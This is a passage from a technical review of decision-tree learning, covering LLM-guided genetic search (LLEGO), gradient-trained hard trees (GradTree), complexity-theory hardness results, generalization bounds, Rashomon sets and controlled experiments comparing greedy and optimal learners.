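Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and measure fitness by balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over the classes. If the four parents range from 0.60 to 0.70, the target is 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.71. The language model extrapolates from these four examples but cannot check whether its tree reaches the target. LLEGO then measures the new tree's fitness on the training data. When Liu and colleagues varied α, the new trees became fitter as it rose from −0.25 to 0.1, but less fit at 0.25, probably because the target was too far above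 the fitness of the examples.

Mutation serves to keep the population varied. LLEGO picks four trees at random regardless of fitness, shows them to the language model without their scores, and asks for several candidates. It then favours the candidates that the language model itself considered unlikely, given the four trees. If a candidate has the log probability ℓ, LLEGO selects it with a weight proportional to

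exp(−ℓ / τ)

where τ controls how strong the preference is. For two candidates with log probabilities of −20 and −30 and τ at 10, the value that Liu and colleagues used, LLEGO picks the less likely one 73% of the time. At a τ of 50, the figure drops to 55%. The reasoning is that an unlikely tree probably differs from those already in the population, and Liu and colleagues found that log probability did correlate with how much a new tree differed from its parents.

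In each generation, LLEGO creates 25 trees by crossover and 25 by mutation, scores them together with the 25 existing trees, and keeps the best 25. It finally returns the tree that does best on separate validation data. The search creates about 1,250 new trees, far fewer than a large run of GeneticTree. But a language model has to write each one, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computation than ordinary genetic search.

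It is less clear how much the language model's knowledge of medicine or finance contributes. When Liu and colleagues removed all descriptions of the task and features from the requests, the search became somewhat less efficient but remained very competitive, so much of the benefit must come from using patterns in the example trees and their scores. The public datasets may also have been in the language model's training data, so Liu and colleagues ran further tests on private data. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and newer models may propose better trees.

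The finished tree is an ordinary hard tree, which people can read and use without the language model. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model's biases could influence the tree. Readers would have to check the splits for them, as with any other tree.

### Why a hard tree has no useful gradient

A genetic learner finds out whether a change helps only by trying it. *Gradient descent* calculates in advance which way to move each number in a model. It needs a *loss*, a measure of error that changes smoothly as the numbers change. For each number, it computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the number increases, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

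new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps. *Backpropagation* computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the calculation, so the learner can adjust every split and leaf at once.

Hard trees do not allow this because the output of a hard split is a *step function*, which is 1 if the feature value reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero on both sides of the step and undefined at the step itself. In the genetic tree for the 20 passengers, raising the faulty threshold from 29.5 to 30 or 31 moves nobody to a different branch. The tree still makes one error, so the slope of the error is zero. The error disappears when the threshold passes 32, but the zero slope does not indicate that a better threshold is less than three years away.

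The choice of feature for a split is also discrete. A program might number fare as 1 and age as 2, but a value of 1.5 would have no meaning.

The class labels in the leaves are easier to handle. The learner can give each leaf a score for every class and convert the scores to probabilities. It can use the *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9, and it changes smoothly in between.

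### Soft trees, oblique trees and grids

Soft trees avoid both problems. They replace the step with the *sigmoid* function,

S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and they apply it to a weighted sum of the features. Every weight then has a slope, and the tree no longer has to choose a feature, because it uses all of them to some degree. Marton traces such models back to work by Jordan and Jacobs in 1994, who trained them with a different algorithm. Gradient descent became the usual method later.

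Soft trees are harder to read than hard ones. A hard, axis-aligned tree of depth three has at most seven splits, each with one feature and one threshold. On data with ten features, a soft tree of the same depth has ten weights and a constant in each split, or 77 numbers in all, and every prediction is a weighted mix of all eight leaves. One remedy is to use only the leaf with the greatest weight. Marton notes that this makes an individual prediction easier to follow but leaves the model as a whole just as hard to read.

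Several later methods keep the weighted sums but send each case down a single path. Norouzi and colleagues (2015) minimize a smoother quantity that always lies above the tree's loss. Blanquero and colleagues (2020) instead keep the soft splits and add a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so each split uses fewer features. These changes shorten what a person has to read, but most splits still combine several features.

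Yang, Morillo and Hospedales took a different approach in 2018 with Deep Neural Decision Trees (DNDT), which cuts each feature separately, so its splits are axis-aligned. DNDT learns where to place each cut by using a soft version of the cut, and a *temperature* setting controls how sharp it is. Every combination of the resulting intervals is a leaf.

The number of leaves therefore depends on the number of features, however simple the task. With one cut per feature, 12 features produce 4,096 (2¹²) leaves. Marton and colleagues used DNDT only on datasets with up to 12 features, as its inventors advised. They add that such a tree is difficult to prune because removing subtrees from the bottom up is not enough.

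The grid also limits which rules the tree can express. With a single cut on age, DNDT cannot isolate an age range such as 38.5 to 55.5. On the Titanic data, the best grid with one cut per feature splits fares into low and high and cuts age at about 18.5. It makes four errors, one more than CART's tree, although both have at least four leaves.

Bruch, Pfeifer and Guillame-Bert (2020) keep the tree's splits hard and axis-aligned but add random noise to its inputs. A 32-year-old then sometimes falls on one side of an age threshold and sometimes on the other. The probability of each changes smoothly as the threshold moves, so the average prediction has a gradient. But the method adjusts only the thresholds. It does not learn which feature each split should use, which matters at least as much in a small tree meant to be read.

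### How GradTree represents a tree

GradTree, the method of Marton and colleagues, learns the features and the thresholds together and produces a hard, axis-aligned tree. During training, it always works with a full tree of a fixed depth d, which has 2^d − 1 splits and 2^d leaves. Three tables of numbers, or *matrices*, describe the tree:

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Numbers at depth 3 with 10 features and 2 classes |
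|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | One per split | One per feature | 70 |
| Thresholds | One per split | One per feature | 70 |
| Leaf scores | One per leaf | One per class | 16 |

GradTree needs these 156 numbers only for training. At any time, it can convert them to an ordinary tree by taking the highest-scoring feature and its stored threshold at each split, and the highest-scoring class at each leaf. The resulting tree has at most seven features, seven thresholds and eight class labels for a person to read.

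A finished split uses only one threshold, but GradTree stores one per feature for each split, because a good threshold for age is useless for income. If training switches a split from age to income and later back to age, the age threshold still has its earlier value and does not have to be learned from scratch.

To choose the feature for a split, GradTree first applies *entmax*, a function that converts the feature scores to shares that add up to one and gives weak features a share of exactly zero. The most common version converts scores of 2, 1 and −1 to shares of about 0.83, 0.17 and 0. A second function, *hardmax*, then replaces the largest share with 1 and the others with 0. The split therefore uses only one feature at a time throughout training, and GradTree never has to turn a finished soft tree into a hard one.

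### One split, forwards and backwards

Suppose a split tests whether a feature is above 0.5, and a case has a value of 0.8 for that feature. In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, GradTree applies the sigmoid function to the difference and gets S(0.3) = 0.574. It rounds this to 1, so the case takes the branch for values above the threshold, as it would in any hard tree.

In the backward pass, which computes the slopes, GradTree skips the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid:

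S(0.3) × (1 − S(0.3)) = 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.244

This combination of a hard forward pass and a smooth backward pass is called the *straight-through operator*, and it takes one line of code. GradTree subtracts 0.574 − 1 = −0.426 from the sigmoid's output, which changes 0.574 to 1. It marks the −0.426 as a constant, so subtracting it does not affect the slope. GradTree handles hardmax the same way, so the slopes for the feature scores come from entmax.

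GradTree uses the slope to decide how to move the threshold. Suppose the other branch would give a better prediction for this case, and the loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the output of the split. Because the threshold is subtracted from the feature value, the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is 0.5 × (−0.244) = −0.122. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.512. The case still takes the same branch, but after about 25 such steps the threshold would pass 0.8 and the case would switch.

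Cases near the threshold have the most influence. The sigmoid's slope is 0.045 at a distance of 3, less than a fifth of its slope at 0.3. Marton and colleagues first rescale every feature to follow a normal distribution, so these distances are in rescaled units rather than years or dollars. Someone has to convert the thresholds back to the original units before a reader can understand the tree.

The slope of 0.5 in this example stands for a comparison between the leaf a case reaches and the leaf it would have reached by taking the other branch at a split. At each split on the case's path, the gradient depends on the difference between the two leaves' scores. If a passenger died and the other leaf gives death a higher score, the gradient pushes the split towards sending that passenger the other way. GradTree can therefore revise the root based on the current lower splits and leaves.

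The feature scores are updated by a similar rule. The gradient for each feature's score depends on the difference between the feature's value and the threshold stored for that feature. The score rises if splitting on the feature would have pushed the case in the direction that lowers the loss. Entmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one, so one feature's weight can increase only if others decrease.

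Each case can update only the splits on its path, which in a full tree of depth eight are eight of the 255 splits. The updates are therefore sparse, and Marton found that plain gradient descent was not enough to train the trees well. GradTree instead uses Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter and smooths the steps over time.

The straight-through operator is an approximation. The true slope of the hard tree is still zero, and a step along the sigmoid's slope may not reduce the errors and may even add some. Marton and colleagues compared the operator with two other ways to choose features. One adds random noise to the choice, and the other starts with a soft choice and gradually hardens it. Both did worse on average, the random one by a wide margin. Marton suggests that random changes near the root disrupt training because they send cases to different parts of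 the tree from one step to the next.

### Training and removing empty branches

GradTree fills the three matrices with random numbers, then repeats the forward and backward passes on small batches of training cases. It sets aside some of the training data for validation and stops when the validation loss no longer improves. Because a bad start can lead to a bad tree, Marton and colleagues train from three random starting points and keep the tree with the lowest validation loss.

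The result is still a full tree, so GradTree sends the training data through it once and removes every branch that no case reaches. In the tuned versions, Marton and colleagues used depths of seven to ten, so training began with 128 to 1,024 leaves, but the pruned trees for two-class data averaged only 54 nodes.

On the Titanic data, GradTree's full tree of depth three has seven splits, and its final tree has five. Marton reports that the final tree classifies all 20 passengers correctly. Its root splits on fare. It predicts survival for high-fare passengers aged between 34.5 and 56.5, and for low-fare passengers younger than 18.5 or older than 80.5. GradTree too can place a threshold anywhere, but here its threshold of 34.5 fell between 32 and 45, while GeneticTree's did not.

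Removing empty branches is a mild form of pruning. It keeps branches that only one training case reaches and splits whose two leaves predict the same class. The loss has no penalty per leaf, so users can limit the tree's size only indirectly, by limiting its depth. Marton and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn during training which nodes to remove.

The size of the matrices further limits how deep the tree can be, because each additional level roughly doubles the number of splits and each feature adds two numbers to every split. Marton puts the practical maximum depth at ten. More features and classes also make training harder, although they don't necessarily make the finished tree larger.

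Like CART, GradTree minimizes a substitute for the number of errors. It uses cross-entropy because gradient descent needs a differentiable loss, and the error count isn't differentiable. GradTree's substitute is easier to replace than CART's, since any differentiable loss works. A genetic learner only compares scores, so it can also use the error count itself, macro F1, or a score that weights some errors more heavily than others.

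### Extensions of GradTree

Marton's 2026 thesis keeps GradTree's matrices and straight-through operator and applies them to other tasks. One extension, GRANDE, replaces the single readable tree with an ensemble to gain accuracy. It trains many trees together and learns how much weight to give each tree for each case. It also swaps the sigmoid for a function whose slope fades more slowly far from the threshold. In early experiments, this change helped the ensembles but made no significant difference for single trees.

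SYMPOL, the other extension, still produces a single tree. It is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The tree's splits test the current situation, and each leaf specifies the next action. SYMPOL trains this tree directly with gradient descent, so a person can inspect the same tree that makes the decisions. Another approach is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but that tree may behave differently from the network in some situations.

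## What has been proved about small and accurate trees

None of the four families of learners is both fast and certain to find the smallest accurate tree. Proofs from complexity theory suggest that the problem itself is hard and that a cleverer method would not change this. Separate statistical proofs address how far we can trust a small tree that fits its training data well.

### Finding the smallest tree

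In *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, Hyafil and Rivest (1976) studied trees that identify an unknown object with yes/no tests. Each leaf holds one object, so all trees for the same objects have the same number of leaves, and the best tree needs the fewest tests on average. They proved that deciding whether there is a tree that averages at most a given number of tests is NP-complete.

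This means that anyone can check a proposed tree quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

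The measures of size that matter to a reader are just as hard to minimize. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tree of a given size or depth can represent a data set without error. Tolerating a few errors often allows a much smaller tree, but it does not make the general problem easier, because that problem includes the case where no errors are allowed.

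NP-hardness concerns the worst case as inputs grow. Particular data sets can still be easy, as ConTree's results show.

Readable trees are small, so a method would be fast enough if its running time grew steeply only with the size of the tree. Trying every way to fill s splits from n candidates takes about n^s steps, which is 10^14 for seven splits and 100 candidates. A method that took 2^s × n² steps would need about 1.3 million. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has a method like the second, whose running time is a function of s multiplied by a fixed power of n.

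Ordyniak and Szeider showed in 2021 that there is probably no algorithm for finding a small tree whose running time is a function of s multiplied by a fixed power of the data size, whether s is the tree's size or its depth, and even if all features are yes/no. The problem is *W[1]-hard*, so such an algorithm would also lead to one for many other problems, such as finding k people in a large network who all know each other. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* adds that the problem becomes tractable if the tree and the number of features are both small, which fits STreeD's running times.

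Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025), in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, show that it is also NP-complete to minimize a finished tree's errors by making a given number of changes to its thresholds, or to its thresholds and features. Their algorithm takes time proportional to (D + 1)^(2d) times a polynomial in the input size, where d is the number of features and D is the number of values a feature can have. With ten values per feature, (D + 1)^(2d) is about 1.8 million for three features and about 7 × 10^20 for ten.

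Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard, even if the tree may have 100 times as many leaves as necessary. The proof covers even learners that can ask for the correct label of any case they make up, which a table of training data does not allow. Unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast learner of any family can guarantee a tree that close to the smallest on every data set.

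### Lower bounds that lost their support in 2026

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best method must be. To prove more precise limits, researchers relied on stronger assumptions, mainly the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) of 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes/no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. ETH is the assumption that, for some fixed c above zero, no method can solve the problem in 2^(cn) steps.

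ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each presented an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof, and an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give a running time whose exponent is a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

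*Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) proved two of the bounds that depended on ETH, using a version of ETH for randomized algorithms. The first applies to data with n yes/no features that a tree with s leaves can label perfectly. A 1989 algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler learns an accurate tree, though not necessarily one as small, in time n^(c × log s) for some constant c. Koch and colleagues showed that no method could bring the exponent down to about log log s. They also showed that just deciding whether a tree of depth d comes close to fitting the data takes time exponential in some power of d.

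*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) extended the bound on learning to *monotone* trees, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a positive prediction negative. A deterministic algorithm for 3-SAT also refutes the randomized version of ETH, so none of these proofs supports its conclusion any longer, though the conclusions could still be true.

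Koch and colleagues derived a stronger bound, which matches the 1989 algorithm. Their proof assumes a conjecture about Set Cover, the problem of covering all items with as few of the given sets as possible. The new algorithms do not refute that conjecture, but the evidence Koch and colleagues cited for it was a series of bounds based on ETH.

Some older results are safer. In 1996, Hancock and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time methods that return a tree only slightly larger than necessary. They assumed that no randomized algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in quasi-polynomial time, and the new algorithms are far too slow to refute that. In 2009, Alekhnovich and colleagues extended the result to returned trees of any size, assuming that no randomized algorithm solves satisfiability in "subexponential" time. This assumption has failed if "subexponential" covers every exponent that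 grows more slowly than n, but it still stands if the term covers only exponents that grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of n.

Some of the lost bounds may be recoverable. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. They do not list decision trees among the problems covered, so someone would have to rework the proofs for trees.

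Ordyniak and Szeider's result assumes FPT ≠ W[1], not ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, now uses the same assumption to recover other bounds. ETH implies this assumption but can no longer be used to argue for it, and the assumption remains open.

None of this makes tree learning faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type brings a gain on inputs with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

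### How greedy splitting makes a tree swell

Hardness results show that every fast method must fail on some datasets. For greedy learners, the standard example is XOR, the "exactly one of two features" rule described earlier, where neither feature has any gain on its own. Each useless feature in the data makes the resulting tree larger.

Suppose a data set contains every combination of ten yes/no features once, which makes 1,024 cases, and the label depends only on whether the first two features match. The smallest perfect tree has four leaves. At the root, all ten features have zero gain, so a learner that breaks ties at random picks a relevant feature with probability 2/10. If it picks one of the other eight, it faces the same problem in each branch, with nine features left.

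Once the learner splits on a relevant feature, the other one separates the classes perfectly, and that part of the tree ends with four leaves. If L(m) is the expected number of leaves when m features remain, then

L(2) = 4

L(m) = (2/m) × 4 + (1 − 2/m) × 2 × L(m − 1)

This gives about 7 leaves with four features, 15 with six, 35 with eight and 90 with ten. All these trees classify every case correctly, so checking only the accuracy would not reveal the problem. Someone reading one of the trees would find useless questions at the top and the same four-leaf pattern repeated below them.

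Pruning cannot repair such a tree, because it removes branches from the bottom up and reaches the useless root split last. Limiting the tree's size does not help either: with a maximum depth of two, the learner finds the perfect tree one time in five, and otherwise its tree classifies half the cases correctly. If the learner stopped whenever the gain was zero, it would never split at all.

In a real sample, the gains are rarely exactly zero, because every feature has a small gain by chance. A useless numeric feature may have hundreds of possible thresholds, and the best of them can easily have a larger gain by chance than a relevant yes/no feature. Each useless split also divides the data, which leaves fewer cases for finding the real pattern further down the tree.

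### When greedy splitting provably works

Kearns and Mansour proved in 1996 that greedy learners such as CART can drive the error towards zero if, at every node, some available split predicts the class at least slightly better than guessing when both classes are weighted equally. XOR fails this condition at the root. The bound on the number of splits rises steeply as the advantage over guessing shrinks, so the result guarantees accuracy but not a small tree.

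*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) builds on this result for trees that may pass difficult cases to a more accurate black-box model. It compares two trees that pass on the same share of cases, one based on CART and one based on the best possible tree. If CART's own tree is close to the best and the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, the two differ in error by at most about 12.5 percentage points. This limit is loose, and over 15 real data sets the paper's three methods, one of which uses exact search, were within 0.6 points of one another on average.

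Other guarantees also limit the size of the greedy tree, but they apply to a different splitting rule, which picks the feature with the most *influence*. A feature's influence is the chance that redrawing its value at random, with the other features fixed, changes the correct label. In the XOR example, redrawing a relevant feature changes its value half the time, and every change reverses the label, so its influence is 0.5. A useless feature has an influence of zero, so a greedy learner using this rule finds the four-leaf tree immediately.

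Blanc, Lange and Tan showed in 2020 that this rule works well when every combination of yes/no features is equally likely. If a tree with s leaves gives the correct labels, the greedy tree reaches an error of ε with at most s^(c × log(s/ε) × log(1/ε)) leaves, for some constant c. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extend the guarantee to features that are "yes" more or less than half the time, as long as they are independent of one another. If the correct tree is a full tree of depth D, their limit on the number of leaves is

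(e/ε)^(D²)

where e is about 2.718. For unbalanced trees, the exponent is the maximum depth times the average depth.

These limits describe how fast the greedy tree can grow as the correct tree grows, but they are far too loose to predict the greedy tree's actual size. For the XOR tree of depth two and an error of 10%, the formula gives a limit of 27.2^4, or about 546,000 leaves, but the method needs four.

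The conditions also exclude most real data, in which features such as age and bank balance are not independent. Moakhar and colleagues cover only yes/no features and do not analyse pruning. Most importantly, they assume that the learner can ask for labels, because a training table does not show what a case's label would have been if one feature had been different.

They describe Gini impurity and entropy as closely related to influence. The relation holds when every feature is "yes" half the time, the features are independent, and a "yes" can push the label in only one direction. If the share of positives then differs by δ between the two branches of a split, the influence is δ/2 and the Gini gain is δ²/2, so both measures rank the features in the same order. In the XOR example, a "yes" pushes the label in either direction depending on the other feature, and the relation fails completely.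 The guarantee therefore explains CART's success only on data without strong interactions of this kind.

Moakhar and colleagues also call their limit nearly the best possible, citing the 2022 bound of Koch and colleagues. That claim no longer has support. The bound assumed ETH and applied to learners that must work for any distribution of cases, not just those with independent features.

### How size limits the gap between training and test error

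Whatever method finds a tree, simple counting shows why its size affects how far its training score can mislead. Take a single tree that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that its error on n random training cases is more than g below its true error:

chance ≤ e^(−2ng²)

With 1,000 cases and a gap of 5 percentage points, this is e^(−5), or 0.7%. But a learner picks the best of many trees, and the winner may simply have been lucky. If there are N trees to choose from, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than g is at most N times as large. Setting N × e^(−2ng²) to 5% and solving for g gives the gap that holds for all N trees at once with 95% confidence:

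g = √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

It remains to count the trees. For a tree with L leaves and k yes/no features, there are k^(L−1) ways to assign features to the L − 1 splits and 2^L ways to assign one of two classes to each leaf. For eight leaves there are 429 possible shapes, so with 50 features

N = 429 × 50^7 × 2^8 ≈ 8.6 × 10^16

Since ln N ≈ 39 and ln 20 ≈ 3, with 1,000 cases g = √(42/2,000) ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percentage points. This also covers smaller trees, because adding splits with the same prediction on both sides turns them into trees with eight leaves.

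| Leaves | Possible trees with 50 features | Gap with 1,000 cases | Gap with 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| 8 | 9 × 10^16 | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 2 × 10^37 | 21 points | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 3 × 10^78 | 30 points | 3.0 points |
| 64 | 2 × 10^161 | 43 points | 4.3 points |

If a tree with eight leaves makes 10% errors on 1,000 training cases, its true error is very probably below about 24%. For a tree with 64 leaves and the same training error, this bound rises to about 53%, which is no better than guessing. With 100,000 cases, both bounds are useful, and accuracy is a much weaker reason to keep the tree small.

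For the 20 Titanic passengers, by contrast, the formula gives a gap of 80 points with six leaves and 20 candidate splits fixed in advance, so even a perfect training score guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on new passengers.

The calculated gap is a maximum, and actual gaps are usually much smaller. The calculation assumes that the training cases are a random sample of the cases the tree will later be used on, and that the user fixed the size limit before seeing the data. If the user chose the limit afterward, the calculated gap must be slightly larger.

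The formula depends on the number of trees the learner could have chosen from, and not on what those trees look like. The table therefore doesn't prove that simpler trees are more likely to be true, a reading Pedro Domingos objected to in 1999. If somebody wrote down 10^16 trees with 1,000 leaves each before seeing the data, and the learner chose only among them, the gap would be no larger than for trees with eight leaves. Small trees have a better guarantee only because there are fewer of them than large trees.

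A tree's size also depends on how the data are described. Adding a column for "exactly one of these two features is yes" reduces the XOR tree from four leaves to two, although the underlying pattern is the same. The counting argument therefore justifies limiting a learner's choices when data are scarce. Whether small trees predict better on typical data has to be tested by experiment.

### Why noisy data often have a simple model

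The guarantee is useful only if some small tree fits the data well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give a reason to expect this. They consider the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is close to the best achievable, and argue that when this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

One version of the argument treats simple models as a random sample from a larger class. If one model in 1,000 belongs to the Rashomon set and the class includes 5,000 simple models, the chance that none of the simple models is in the set is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

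Noise makes the set larger. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, a model with an error of x on the correct labels has an error of 0.3 + 0.4x on the noisy ones. A complicated model's error then rises from 2% to 30.8%, and a simple tree's rises from 12% to 34.8%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so a user who accepts any model within five points of the best could now choose the simple tree.

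This calculation assumes that noise affects all cases equally. The sampling argument assumes that good models are as common among simple models as in the whole class, which may not be true. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Semenova and her co-authors that even large Rashomon sets, which allow five percentage points of extra error, make up only about 10^−37 percent of all the models considered. At that rate, a random sample would need around 10^39 simple models to be likely to include a good one, but there are only about 10^17 trees with up to eight leaves on 50 features.

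For trees that people can read, the argument therefore depends mostly on its other version, which assumes that complicated models have simple ones close to them. This is plausible for many noisy data sets about people, but it can fail. If a noise-free label depends on whether an odd number of ten features are "yes", any leaf reached without testing all ten is right only half the time. A perfect tree then needs 1,024 leaves, and no small tree is nearly as accurate.

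### Listing all the good trees

Decision trees are one of the few kinds of model for which researchers can list the Rashomon set instead of reasoning about its size. Xin and colleagues published an exact algorithm for this in 2022. Listing the set is a larger task than finding one optimal tree. With 20 features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees of depth four.

PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, lists nearly all of the set in far less time and memory. It first sets a limit on a tree's loss, which is its errors plus its leaf penalties. If the best known tree has a loss of 100 and the user tolerates 3% more, the limit is 103. For each possible root split, PRAXIS estimates the loss of the two branches with a fast method based on LicketySPLIT. It drops a split with estimated branch losses of 60 and 45, because the total is over the limit. It keeps a split with estimates of 55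 and 46, and then looks for all left branches with a loss of up to 103 − 46 = 57. If it later finds a right branch with a lower loss, it raises the limit for the left.

PRAXIS may miss some trees when the estimate is too high, but Heile and colleagues report that it regularly recovers almost the full set. Its running time is at most a polynomial multiple of the size of the set, while the exact algorithms can take exponential time for each tree they list.

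The lists turn out to be long, partly because they contain the same model many times over. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, call two trees *decision equivalent* if they make the same prediction for every possible case. They counted the trees of depth three or less whose penalized error was within 0.01 of the best, then kept one tree from each equivalent group:

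| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Trees with different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 12,785 | 641 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 436 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 4,267 |
| FICO (credit) | 8,086 | 752 |

These are averages over five parts of each data set. An earlier check, which treated all yes/no features as unrelated, left 2,135 trees for COMPAS. The new method also accounts for the fact that anyone younger than 30 is younger than 40, so it finds many more duplicates. The counts are still too high, because two trees may differ only for cases that hardly exist, such as a tumour cell with a large area and a small perimeter in the Wisconsin data.

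Even after this reduction, hundreds of trees with at most eight leaves fit each data set about equally well. Any one of them is a usable model, but it is weak evidence about which features matter, because another tree that is nearly as good may leave out one of its features or split on a different one first. A reader who sees only one tree cannot tell whether a missing feature is irrelevant or another feature took its place.

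Equivalent trees can also give different explanations for the same decision. The loan tree makes the same decisions whatever the order of its three questions, so there are six equivalent chains. For an applicant who fails all three tests, the reason given would be the loan, the balance or the applicant's age, depending on which question came first. The path shows how this tree reached its decision, but the order of the questions can be arbitrary.

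Heile and colleagues point out that a user can also search a long list of good trees for the fairest one, or for one that avoids a certain feature or agrees with expert knowledge, with little loss of accuracy. The list also makes it safer to draw conclusions about the data, because a feature that every near-optimal tree uses is much more likely to matter than one that appears in a single tree. Researchers should remove equivalent trees before counting how many use a feature. Otherwise a pattern gets more weight simply because it can be written as a tree in more ways.

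## Controlled experiments on search effort, tree size and error

On real data, nobody knows which tree would classify every future case correctly, or whether one exists. Researchers therefore can't be sure whether a learned tree is too large or too small, or whether a split reflects a real pattern or an accident of the sample. They can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They draw a tree at random, use it to label generated cases, and give a learner only the labelled cases. Because they know the true tree, they can count the splits the learner missed and the ones it didn't need. They can also vary one condition at a time, such as the amount of noise, and repeat each setting thousands of times.

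Results on artificial data depend on how the researchers generate the trees and the cases. The features are usually independent and evenly spread, and the labels follow a simple rule by construction. Hospital records and loan applications may not have these properties.

### How close greedy trees come to the true tree

Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Decision Tree Induction*, tested greedy splitting on more than 130,000 artificial data sets. Computing an optimal tree for each would have taken too long, so they generated the data from trees known to be optimal. Each was a full tree with random splits, whose leaves divided the feature space into rectangles. They gave neighbouring rectangles different classes, so a tree with fewer leaves would have to merge two neighbours of different classes and could not classify both correctly.

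For each setting, they drew 100 true trees and 50 training sets from each tree, and grew a greedy tree on every training set. The choice between entropy and Gini impurity made no significant difference. With 1,000 noise-free cases, two features and no pruning, the averages were:

| Leaves in true tree | Leaves in greedy tree | Test accuracy | Depth of true tree | Depth of greedy tree | Splits per test case in greedy tree |
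|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8 | 99.5% | 3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 98.7% | 4 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 40.4 | 97.2% | 5 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 71.7 | 94.3% | 6 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

The greedy trees had 12% to 29% more leaves than the true trees and were up to nearly twice as deep, but a typical test case passed through no more splits than in the true tree. In a full tree, every case takes the longest path. A greedy tree is lopsided, so many cases reach a leaf early and only a few follow the long branches. Checking a single prediction therefore involves no more splits, on average, with the greedy tree, but reading the whole model means going through more rules, some of them much longer.

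The true tree is the smallest one for the whole map, but a smaller tree may fit a training sample that doesn't cover the whole map. In another noise-free setting, with 100 cases per class, unpruned greedy trees classified every training case correctly with an average of 31.1 leaves, although the true trees had 32. An optimal learner might have found smaller trees still for those samples, so comparing a greedy tree with the true tree can understate how much larger it is than the smallest tree that fits the sample.

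Murthy and Salzberg concluded that greedy learners capture the underlying pattern more accurately and reliably as noise-free data increase. Their results support this for accuracy but not for tree size. When the underlying tree had eight leaves, increasing the training cases from 200 to 1,000 raised test accuracy from 97.5% to 99.5%, but the greedy trees grew from an average of 8.5 leaves to 9.8. When the underlying tree had 16 leaves, going from 400 cases to 1,000 increased the average from 17.5 leaves to 20.7. A likely reason is that a larger sample contains more cases near the borders between classes, and a greedy tree whose upper splits are in the wrong place needs extra splits to classify them correctly.

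With noise, by contrast, the learned trees were smaller than the true ones, because Murthy and Salzberg pruned the trees whenever they added noise. For true trees with 32 leaves, the pruned trees had about 22 leaves when 5% of the training labels were wrong and 23 when 25% were. Test accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.1% over the same range. Pruning kept the noise from enlarging the trees, but it left them too small to express the true pattern.

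### Optimal and greedy learners on the same artificial data

By the 2020s, optimal learners were fast enough to include in such experiments. Van der Linden and colleagues ran STreeD and CART on data generated from random trees of depth three. They used 1,000 training cases and three numeric features, except when varying those numbers, and repeated every setting 1,000 times.

They compared the splits of each learned tree with those of the true tree using two percentages. The *true discovery rate* is the share of the true tree's splits that the learner found, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of the learned tree's splits that are not in the true tree. If the true tree has seven splits and a learned tree has ten, six of them correct, the true discovery rate is 6/7, or 86%, and the false discovery rate is 4/10, or 40%.

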